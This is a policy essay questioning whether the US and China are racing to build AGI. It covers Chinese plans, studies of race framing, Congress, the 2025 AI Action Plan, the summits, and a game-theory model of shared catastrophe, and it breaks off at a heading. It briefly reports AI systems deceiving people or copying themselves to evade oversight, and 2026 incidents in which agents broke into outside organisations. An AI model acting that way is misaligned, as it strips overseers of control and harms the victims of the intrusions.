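Amodei's old argument for haste and his new one for slowing down both assume that China is racing too. Anyone who speaks of a race with China makes four factual claims: that both countries want the same thing, that there is a finish line, that the winner keeps the prize, and that the loser suffers badly. Some of these can be true without the others. For example, two armies can compete for decades with no finish line, and a country can suffer from falling behind even if nobody ever wins.

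### What Beijing's plans aim at

China's State Council used the language of a race in its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set out to build a "first-mover advantage", according to DigiChina's translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). It also admitted that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, high-end chips and talent.

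The plan's numerical targets are for the size of the industry, though. The council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. China could meet all three targets without inventing anything before the United States did.

In August 2025 China's State Council issued the AI+ Initiative, its programme for spreading AI through the economy. The full text, available in English as CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its main targets are for adoption, and the council wants the use of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also wants AI used in crop breeding, elder care, disaster relief and bidding for public contracts.

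China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026 and which runs to 2030, mentions AGI in part of one sentence. After encouraging work on agents, robots and other technologies, the plan adds "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", according to EUCLERA's full translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Under brain science, it also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

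Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from that sentence. One forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, takes its brevity as a sign that the drafters did not understand AGI. The writer Johanna Costigan thinks they did. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, she points out that AGI is in the five-year plan but not in the government's 2026 work report, which suggests long-term interest without urgency. She adds that the Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI and refers to the range of uses, whereas American definitions usually stress human-like intelligence. The two governments may therefore mean different things by AGI.

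Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. He sees the AI+ Initiative as continuing that approach. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly describes the five-year plan as putting wide deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the most advanced models.

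The documents give little support to the idea that Beijing is racing to build AGI first. They fit much better with the Trump administration's idea of a race to supply the world's technology. In both the five-year plan and the AI+ Initiative, Beijing wants to spread open-source Chinese technology abroad, where the two governments want some of the same customers. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, finds "striking similarities" between the five-year plan and Trump's AI Action Plan, since both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to speed up its development and use.

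### What Chinese companies want and can afford

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their funding does not match that ambition. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing combined, Transformer reports, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts the American "race to AGI", in which companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, with several Chinese races for other goals.

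Chinese researchers also disagree more than American ones about how to reach AGI. The dominant view in Silicon Valley is that training language models with ever more computing power will produce it. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute for general AI, doubts this. He and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao argue that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

However, low spending is ambiguous evidence. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese labs, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, their budgets show what they can afford, but perhaps not what they would do with American resources. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, writing for DigiChina, thinks American chip controls are pushing Beijing to get more out of the hardware it has,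 for example by sending work to underused data centres.

Even so, Chinese models are close behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly two to three months in the spring of 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. It notes that the gap narrowed while Washington was tightening its controls. According to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), Chinese developers made seven of the 28 top-ranked models on one widely used index in March. A gap in months is a rough measure because it depends on which tests the estimator picks and when each company releases a model.

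It is also easier to stay close to a leader than to pass one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee that distillation improves a model only up to a point and that Chinese labs have made genuine innovations, which American researchers recognise. A gap of three months shows that Chinese companies can keep up, but not whether they could lead if American companies stopped advancing.

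### The case for believing in the race

The best evidence for a race is military. The defence publisher Janes reports that China's five-year plan prioritises the army's move to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins". Armed forces that prepare partly against each other pursue the same thing, relative strength, whether or not either government believes in AGI.

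Chinese officials also often talk about competition. In the five-year plan, they aim to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition" and to gain a leading or co-leading position in more fields. Chorzempa notes military metaphors such as storming "heavily fortified positions". They also promise "extraordinary measures" to support leadership in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The comparison with electricity may understate Beijing's interest, since Arcesati writes in *China’s next five-year bet on AI* that for Beijing AI is unlike any other general-purpose technology.

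A published plan may not show what a government intends. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, warns against taking the calm of Chinese discussion at face value, because the state decides what AI is for, censors articles that run against its aims and punishes executives who seem too independent. DeepSeek's founder rarely gives interviews. Wang is writing about the absence of public opposition to AI, but her point also applies to the absence of AGI from published plans. A government that wanted to reach AGI first would have a good reason to keep quiet, since an announcement would invite tighter chip controls.

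A government can also change its intentions faster than it can build data centres. Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI programme on the American model would need. But the five-year plan provides for nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power and for feasibility studies of ultra-large computing clusters. Schaefer treats the scheduling as a way to cut waste, which is probably its purpose, but it would also help a government that later decided to concentrate its chips on one project.

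Taken far enough, though, the argument from secrecy makes every plan evidence of a race, whether or not it mentions AGI, because any omission can be read as concealment. Hiding a top priority would also make it harder to carry out in China's system. Wang describes how the state uses directives, subsidies and procurement to move local governments, banks and companies in one direction, and a five-year plan is one of the main ways of telling them what that direction is. A secret military project could do without such signals, but a national effort to outbuild Silicon Valley would find that much harder.

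### What the loser would suffer

American officials fear dependence on Chinese AI. Vice President Vance has said that if the United States paused, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The Chinese government also fears dependence, and has more reason to, because Washington has already cut off its access to the best chips. The stakes are real, but the race framing doesn't quite fit them, because both countries can become less dependent at the same time. If China learns to make its own advanced chips, American suppliers lose sales, but the United States does not become dependent on anyone.

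The economist Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), points out that components make up about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods. She worries most about countries other than the United States and China, because the arms race metaphor turns a hard question about their supply chains into a choice between two camps.

Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, makes a more ambitious case for caring who wins. He thinks AI will change the norms of war, the power of states over their citizens, human genetics and the risk of catastrophe, and that China's aims in these areas are bad. China is already selling surveillance technology to other governments, and he considers its safety culture deficient. Because he sees little chance of real cooperation, he thinks even near-equal capabilities are dangerous, since two close rivals would push each other to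 lower their standards. He therefore argues that the United States should extend its lead as far as it can.

Drexel concedes that the stakes call for cooperation, but his conclusion holds only if cooperation is out of reach. That is a judgement about Beijing's willingness to bargain, which the 2026 talks can test. His remedy also depends on the United States being able to open and keep a wide lead. If the gap is two or three months, the two countries are already in the near-equality he warns about, and the United States is pursuing a wider lead under the same conditions that he thinks weaken standards.

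### Whether anyone can finish and keep the prize

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that nobody can win in the way the race metaphor suggests. The two law professors accept that a lead in AI is worth having, but they contrast the space race, which had a clear end in an American flag on the Moon, with a military contest in which states accumulate AI capabilities with no fixed endpoint. A state could win that contest for good only by permanently disabling its rival, through conquest, destruction or a threat of annihilation. Arbel and Tokson write that officials who have this in mind should say so in public.

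They also argue, as Abiri does, that the leader cannot keep its discoveries to itself. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It disclosed little about how o1 worked, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, which was the most valuable thing to know. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Theft shortens leads further, because AI companies guard their models less well than governments guard nuclear secrets. Many users also switch between models according to price and convenience.

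Arbel and Tokson name two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades, stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography. They set these aside because such leads rest on industrial capacity and know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. But chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet lithography to print the most advanced chips, including those for AI, so the second example supports their opponents' case. How long a lead in AI lasts depends on whether ideas, which spread fast, or chipmaking machines, which spread slowly, are scarcer at the time.

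The exception they take most seriously is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system does the research that produces a better one, which then does the same. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes how this idea shapes American talk of a race. If automating AI research is decisive, whoever starts first wins, so the race is to reach self-improvement. According to current assessments, China is not close to starting.

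The value of a head start in that case depends on how fast the gains compound. Suppose both countries' systems improve at the same steady rate once the process begins, but one country begins twelve weeks earlier. If capability doubles every twelve weeks, the leader's systems stay twice as capable as the follower's while the process lasts. If it doubles every two weeks, they stay 64 times as capable. If each improvement is harder to find than the last and growth keeps slowing, the follower's systems eventually become almost as capable as the leader's.

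Arbel and Tokson expect something like the last case. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that the final bottlenecks will be hardware, industry and electricity, where China has advantages of its own. China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, according to Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins in the DigiChina collection. Someone who expects doubling every two weeks will reject Arbel and Tokson's conclusion because of a belief about AI research that has little to do with China.

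Even if the race had a finish line, reaching it first would not guarantee a benefit. *Contain and verify*, an essay by a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that getting a powerful AI system first is not enough for a good outcome. Arbel and Tokson compare deploying a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control to "a race toward a brick wall". In that case the winner suffers along with the loser, so the race frame's fourth claim, that losing is what hurts, also fails.

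### How a false belief can come true

Even a mistaken belief in a race can produce one. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", meaning it makes itself true through the actions it inspires, and they explain it with the security dilemma. American officials believe that China is racing, so they restrict its access to chips and speed up their own programmes. Beijing cannot tell whether these measures are defensive, so it prepares for the worst and puts more money and authority behind domestic technology. American officials then point to the new Chinese spending as proof that they were right. Each government may be acting sensibly on what it sees, and neither needs to have wanted a race.

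In the summary of his essay for *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection from Cambridge's Bennett School, the historian Sir Lawrence Freedman describes how states get locked into competitions driven as much by domestic pressure as by real need. American fears of a Soviet missile gap during the Cold War are the usual example. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project, accepts that nations will compete over AI but objects to calling it an arms race, because she thinks the term encourages nationalism and leaves less room for collaboration.

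Chinese plans offer some evidence of this mechanism. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing for DigiChina, compares the latest five-year plan with its predecessor, which predates the American chip controls. The earlier plan treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernisation. The new one puts more emphasis on security and is much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. But generative AI took off between the two plans, and China would have given it more attention anyway. Beijing had also been investing in its chip industry for years before the controls.

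The belief that the United States and China are racing to build AGI has been at most partly self-fulfilling. American pressure has probably made China more eager to do without American technology, but on the public evidence it has not led Beijing to adopt the goal that American believers in the race attribute to it.

Racing with China explains less of the hurry inside the United States than critics of the race framing suggest. Arbel and Tokson expect that AI labs would balance speed and safety more carefully without a policy built on racing. But Coyle observes that the leading companies are in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share, and that people wrongly assume states are in the same kind of fight. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for the same customers even without a race with China.

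### What would tell a race from parallel development

Two countries can develop the same technology quickly, for their own reasons, without racing. This looks like a race from outside because both produce rising budgets and better models. The two should differ in what each government gives up for speed and in how it responds to the other.

| What to watch | If China is racing to AGI | If it is developing AI for its own ends | Evidence so far |
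|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Its labs may use the best chips they can get | The state accepts slower progress to build up its own suppliers | Beijing presses labs to use domestic hardware |
| Computing power | The state concentrates it on a few frontier projects | Many users share it | Plans for sharing, along with studies of ultra-large clusters |
| Best models | Labs keep them secret | Labs release them when that helps adoption | Many open releases |
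| American moves | Chinese deadlines and budgets follow them | Chinese deadlines and budgets follow domestic goals | More stress on self-reliance since the chip controls; no public AGI deadline |

The evidence on chips is the most telling because China's policy there holds back its own labs. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes the pressure on Chinese labs to use domestic hardware. A government that expected the first country to reach AGI to dominate the world would be unlikely to slow its own labs to help local chipmakers. It might do so if it expected a long contest in which Washington could cut off supplies again, so the policy is evidence against a sprint more than against rivalry in general. This is easier to check now that the United States has cleared sales of H200 chips to ten Chinese firms. If Beijing lets its best labs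 buy as many as they can, the case for a sprint gets stronger.

Open releases are weaker evidence. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale who also wrote for DigiChina, explains them as a commercial bet. A company short of computing power can reasonably give its model away and compete on efficiency. It would be stronger evidence if a Chinese lab took the lead and kept publishing its best work. Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to stop releasing their models openly.

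The most revealing test would be a slowdown by American frontier developers. If Beijing wants to reach AGI first, it would probably use the slowdown to put chips and money into overtaking them. If Chinese labs depend heavily on following American ones, their progress should slow too, since they would have less to copy. And if Beijing mainly wants AI in hospitals and factories, the slowdown should have little effect on what it does.

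## What government texts and AI summits ask, and what they leave out

China's published plans barely mention AGI, and the American plan that made the race official policy does not mention it at all. Critics blame the race frame for such gaps. Researchers have been counting and coding race language in news articles, strategies and hearings since 2020, but most of them were looking for that language, and their coding schemes paid little attention to catastrophe.

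### Race language in the news, 2012 to 2020

CSET's *Mainframes* (2020) was the first of two early studies from the Washington research centre. Its researchers searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, published between 2012 and 2019, for descriptions of AI development as a race between governments or companies. They classified each use as motivation (urging a change), explanation (describing the world) or critique of the frame itself. Explanation was the most common. In the United States, the people who used the frame to urge change came mostly from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The study warns that the arms-race narrative "obscures more than it reveals", although CSET alumni later helped to design the chip controls.

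In the second study, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and looked for four frames in the 125,567 that mentioned AI.

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but it appeared in only 1.3 percent of the AI articles from 2020. About 97 percent of all AI articles used none of the four, and many were plain financial news.

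The method also overcounts race framing. The researchers counted an article if a word such as "battle", "rivalry" or "arms race" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so an article about two companies fighting over staff counted as much as one about two rival states. PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses. In The New York Times, killer robots came up slightly more often than competition.

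The study had no separate frame for catastrophe. It used "existential risk" and "threat to humanity" as search terms for its killer robots frame, alongside the laws of war and a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. It therefore can't show how often the news discussed human extinction, let alone whether talk of a race reduced that discussion.

The killer-robots figures also show why word counts cannot establish that one topic pushed out another. Journalists used this frame 96 times in 2020, twice the average of 48 a year over the previous eight years. Its share of AI articles still fell after peaking in 2015 because coverage of other AI topics grew much faster, and by 2020 it was the rarest of the four frames. Even if the number of uses had fallen, the cause could have been the end of a campaign, a new editor or a lack of news.

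### Strategy papers

In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter summarise an analysis of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They coded whether a government expected shared gains or gains at others' expense, which organisations it wanted to bring together, what motivated it, and how it understood AI. All three governments wavered between the two kinds of gain and mixed security aims with prosperity and status. *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, the English account by the university group PEASEC, adds that opportunities for cooperation across borders exist but are rarely used.

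All three presented AI mainly as a tool of national interest and seldom as a superintelligence. But the analysis also found government texts that discuss risks ranging from job losses and bias to the loss of human control. The strategies it cites date mostly from 2017 to 2021, when few governments were thinking about superintelligence, so the race framing isn't needed to explain why the strategies seldom discuss it.

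Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, read government documents from the same three powers as stories. They conclude that the American and Chinese stories point to an intensifying race, with the EU as more of a bystander that hopes to write the rules. Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023) had set out the method in *Narratives of Tech Wars*. They coded the setting (such as a hostile or a cooperative world), the protagonists (such as heroes and villains) and the plot (what a government wants and how it means to get it). All three researchers read the same trial documents and revised the coding scheme twice before coding the rest.

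Explicit references to the other powers were "often few and far between", so they also coded phrases such as "competitors" and judged from the context who was meant. That is reasonable, but some of the rivalry they report depends on their own reading. Their scheme separates hopeful from worried views of AI but doesn't distinguish between kinds of worry, so a government afraid of biased hiring software could receive the same code as one afraid of losing control of AI.

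This kind of reading can still reveal things a keyword search would miss. Some scholars see old stereotypes of an Asian threat to the West in American writing about the race, and these stereotypes depend more on imagery than any single word. Politicians also openly assign the roles of hero and villain. In June 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain", according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

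Two newer projects count risks directly but use different rules. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database that scores more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on how well they cover each of 24 types of risk. A document scores well on a risk only if it refers to it clearly and spends several sentences on it. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state committees on AI, counts every risk a report mentions, however briefly. A strategy with one clause about losing control of AI would count as covering the subject under the second rule but as barely touching it under the first. Claims that governments ignore the subject are therefore unclear unless they specify how much text would count as attention.

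### What members of Congress bring up

The nearest thing to a count of what members of Congress say about AI is *What Washington Says About AGI*, an informal survey in a forum post that seems to date from the winter of 2025–26. The writer had one language model collect every member's public statements on AI and a second model score them. The search found nothing substantial from 151 members. Most of the others mentioned China, and only about 20 took AGI seriously. The writer checked many of the quotations but calls the scores noisy.

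The post lists 21 members who take AGI seriously and describes seven of them as caring only or mainly about losing to China. Representative Nancy Mace, one of the seven, said that if America falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". She comes close to stating the crowding-out openly, since she acknowledges the other risks and ranks them below defeat. But the post describes the other 14 as worrying at least somewhat about safety, and some members, such as Representative Nathaniel Moran, worry about both safety and China.

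A House hearing about China in June 2025 shows how talk of an AI race can lead to talk of catastrophe. One witness, Beall (2025), told members that the United States was in two AI races with China. The first was a familiar contest for economic, military and geopolitical advantage. The second was a race towards superintelligence, which he said got less attention because it had no precedent. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from "The Matrix" in which the last humans fight machines that have escaped their control. Within a few sentences, he moved from that loss of control to the prospect of Chinese control, warning that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

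Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that another member, Representative Jill Tokuda, asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could produce an AI that the whole world would have to contend with. A keyword search would find both race and catastrophe language in the same hearing, but could not distinguish her use of them from Krishnamoorthi's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that some people even treat the risk of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, as an argument for racing.

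Another argument against stopping, besides China, is that AI is inevitable. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* sorts statements from the six Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony, by the assumptions behind them, and this assumption appeared often. In the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, set aside the idea of a pause because he thought companies would not stop. "I don't think it's going to happen", he said, and he compared the situation to the Gold Rush, with everybody after the gold and few people to enforce any law. Two of that day's witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter asking for a six-month pause.

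The study concludes that Blumenthal was unwilling even to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. That goes too far. Even if he thought a pause hopeless, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed in September 2023 that developers of powerful models be required to get a licence from a regulator.

Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes Republicans and Democrats using the race to justify different policies, so how often a member uses the word is a poor guide to what that member wants. Events seem to have changed Congress's questions faster than changes in vocabulary did. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that by September, after AI agents had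 broken into outside organisations, members of both parties were proposing rules amid concern that developers were losing control of their models. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar asked the House Speaker for hearings before such an incident led to "a much larger catastrophe".

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance, which it compares to the space race. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. It recommends more than 90 actions, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

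The document contains a good deal about safety that its title does not suggest. It acknowledges that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood and that developers often cannot explain a particular output. It recommends that the Pentagon's research agency lead a research programme on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), methods of controlling AI, and resistance to attack. It also calls for federal experts to test frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

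The biosecurity section is the most concrete. Research institutions that receive federal money could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers. An institution that ignored this requirement would risk losing its funding.

Set against the five existential questions, the plan comes out as follows.

| Question | What the plan contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
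| Should anyone build systems that may escape human control? | Research on interpretability and control | Whether to build them at all |
| What chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and who consents? | Nothing | Both halves of the question |
| What would trigger a stop? | Tests of frontier models and preparation for AI incidents | Any result that would halt a developer |
| How could rivals verify restraint? | Ways to check where exported chips are | Any restraint by the United States to verify |
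| What follows if one side wins? | Prosperity, American standards and military strength | The loser's reaction, and whether the winner keeps control |

The race affects why the drafters want interpretability. They worry that an unpredictable system is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. People who fear a loss of control are also concerned about how little is understood about how models work, but they ask whether anyone should build a stronger system before understanding the present one. The drafters see this ignorance as an obstacle to using AI, so for them more research is enough.

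The chip provisions are similar. They propose location checks to catch smuggling, because the aim is to keep chips from rivals. The same technology could help two governments check that neither was secretly training a larger model than agreed, but the provisions don't address such an agreement.

In the consultation before the plan, at least one organisation raised the first question: the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a moratorium on AI systems that could escape human control. The plan neither adopts the idea nor explains why not. Calling this omission a non-decision would require evidence that the race argument was the reason for it. White House advisers such as Sriram Krishnan thought AGI was far off, which would give them no reason to discuss a moratorium on it, regardless of competition with China.

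In the same month, the European Commission published a code of practice in which loss of control is one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The Commission had similar information but was less focused on a race, which may explain why it took up the subject. The different purposes of the two documents may explain it equally well, since the code regulates developers, whereas the Action Plan promotes an industry. Europe's own promotional strategy, the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, deals mostly with computing power, data, skills and adoption.

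Cooperative language can also serve a competitive motive. Davutoğlu's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* contrasts the American plan with the governance initiative that China announced days later. It interprets both as bids for legitimacy, with Beijing competing by calling for cooperation.

### Four summits

The international AI summits give a longer view, because several governments signed some of the texts and refused others.

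| Summit | Title | Main signatories | Place of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Named in the declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China | Described in detail in the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries, including China and India, without the US and UK | General references to safety |
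| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | General references to security and trust |

At Bletchley, the signatories acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They named deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control as two sources. They also supported an international scientific report on the risks, but did not agree to slow down or to forbid anything.

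At the Seoul summit, ministers went further, describing models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, promised to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. This is the closest the summits have come to addressing what to build and when to stop. But the promise was voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds.

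The joint statement in Paris on inclusive and sustainable AI covered wider access, work, energy use and the digital divide. The British government refused to sign it. A spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. The American government gave no separate explanation for not signing, but Vice President Vance had made its attitude plain in his speech. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

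Britain and the United States refused to sign for different reasons. Britain complained that the text said too little about the dangers to national security, while Vance complained that other governments worried and regulated too much. Only the American reason fits the idea that treating AI as a race crowds out safety.

A year later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, whose commitments were voluntary and required little of it. The government had not softened its position, and Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that it rejected global governance of AI.

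Loss of control remained part of the process after Seoul, but it had moved from texts that leaders negotiate to a scientific report that experts write. The report, which began at Bletchley, covers the subject at length. Full editions came out shortly before both the Paris and New Delhi summits, but leaders can welcome such a report without answering any of the questions in it.

### New names for two safety institutes

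Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its research on how people might lose control of AI, the work that mattered most to those worried about catastrophe.

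The American institute changed more. Its head stepped down in February 2025, and in June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The department told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. It did not list loss of control. Even so, the center remained the industry's main contact for testing, and a month later the Action Plan gave it several of the evaluations.

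### Other reasons for the change

A change of government explains the American record better than the race frame does. Biden's officials believed in the race at least as firmly as Trump's, yet they signed the summit declarations at Bletchley and Seoul and required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests. The frame stayed much the same while the policy changed, so the likelier causes are the hostility to regulation and doubts about AGI among Trump's advisers. A change of government explains Britain's retreat from safety less well, because Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation for developers of the most powerful models.

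The hosts' priorities mattered too. France used its Paris summit to attract investment, and President Macron announced about 109 billion euros for AI and presented Europe as rejoining the race. But the summit's two special envoys, Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, later contributed to the Bennett School anthology that contests the arms-race frame. Catastrophic risk received less attention at a summit whose organisers included critics of the race, and they could have preferred subjects such as access and public benefit for reasons unrelated to beating China.

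The number of participants also grew. A country without a leading AI company can do something about access to computing power, local languages and jobs, but little about whether an American company trains a dangerous model. India made access a central theme in New Delhi. This may have made catastrophic risk a lower priority, though the summit could have given weight to both. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all signed the warning at Bletchley, and a global disaster would harm people in those countries too.

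Many officials and scholars also doubt that the catastrophe is real. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from 233 search results. They found bold claims with little support and frequent comparisons of AI to a human rival, and they want regulators to focus on present harms. A government that agrees with them has a respectable reason to leave extinction out of its strategy. However, their literature search ended in September 2024, long before the incidents of 2026 made loss of control a practical problem for developers. Their political account is weaker still. They write that Vance's ties to the technology investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, which is hard to reconcile with Vance's speech in Paris.

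Doubt about AGI probably explains more of the Action Plan's omissions than the race does, and the hosts' choices probably explain more of the change between the Seoul and Paris summits. The race framing most clearly affects how Washington justifies the result. Vance could have justified not discussing safety by saying the danger was remote, but he talked about winning instead.

Drafting records could help distinguish between these explanations. If a delegation struck a passage on loss of control from the Paris statement because it might help China, that would be direct evidence that the race frame shaped the text. If the French hosts never wrote such a passage, their own priorities would be the more likely reason for its absence.

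## How leaving out a shared catastrophe changes the decision

The AI Action Plan does not state what chance of a catastrophe would be acceptable. Whatever the reason, this omission can change which policy looks rational. An invented game shows how. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2, because both spend heavily and neither pulls ahead. The numbers are arbitrary and stand for whatever a government values, such as security or wealth.

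Each state in this game should race. If its rival holds back, racing brings 5 instead of 3, and if its rival races, racing brings 2 instead of 0. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An official who sees AI this way doesn't need to find out what the rival intends, because racing is the better choice either way.

Now suppose that racing can cause a catastrophe in which each state loses 20, no matter which of them caused it. The probability is 12 percent if one state races and 20 percent if both do, so each state's expected loss is 2.4 in the first case and 4 in the second. In the last column of the table, the probability if both race is 30 percent instead of 20.

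| | Catastrophe left out | Risk of 12% with one racer, 20% with two | Risk of 12% with one racer, 30% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2.6 for the racer, −2.4 for the other | 2.6 for the racer, −2.4 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | −2 each | −4 each |
| Best choice | Race, whatever the rival does | Do what the rival does | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

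The middle column is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and prefers to race otherwise. A state unsure of its rival should show restraint if it thinks the rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. In the last column, restraint is the better choice even if the rival is certain to race.

Without the catastrophe, racing is worth 2 more than restraint, whatever the rival does. If a catastrophe means a loss of 20, racing is worse than restraint when a state's own decision to race raises the risk by more than 10 percentage points. In the middle column, starting a race adds 12 points and joining one adds 8. In the last column, joining one adds 18.

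To reason this way, a government would need to know how much risk its own programme adds, given what its rival is doing. An overall estimate of the danger from AI would not be enough. Officials who do not consider the danger have no reason to ask for either figure.

Convincing one government may not be enough. Suppose one state believes the risks in the middle column are real and the other ignores them. The second state will race, and the first, knowing this, does best to race too. Both end up with −2, just as they would if nobody had raised the danger. With the risks in the last column, the state that believes them would hold back even though the other races. That would cut the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 12 percent but let the other state win.

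### What defeat would cost

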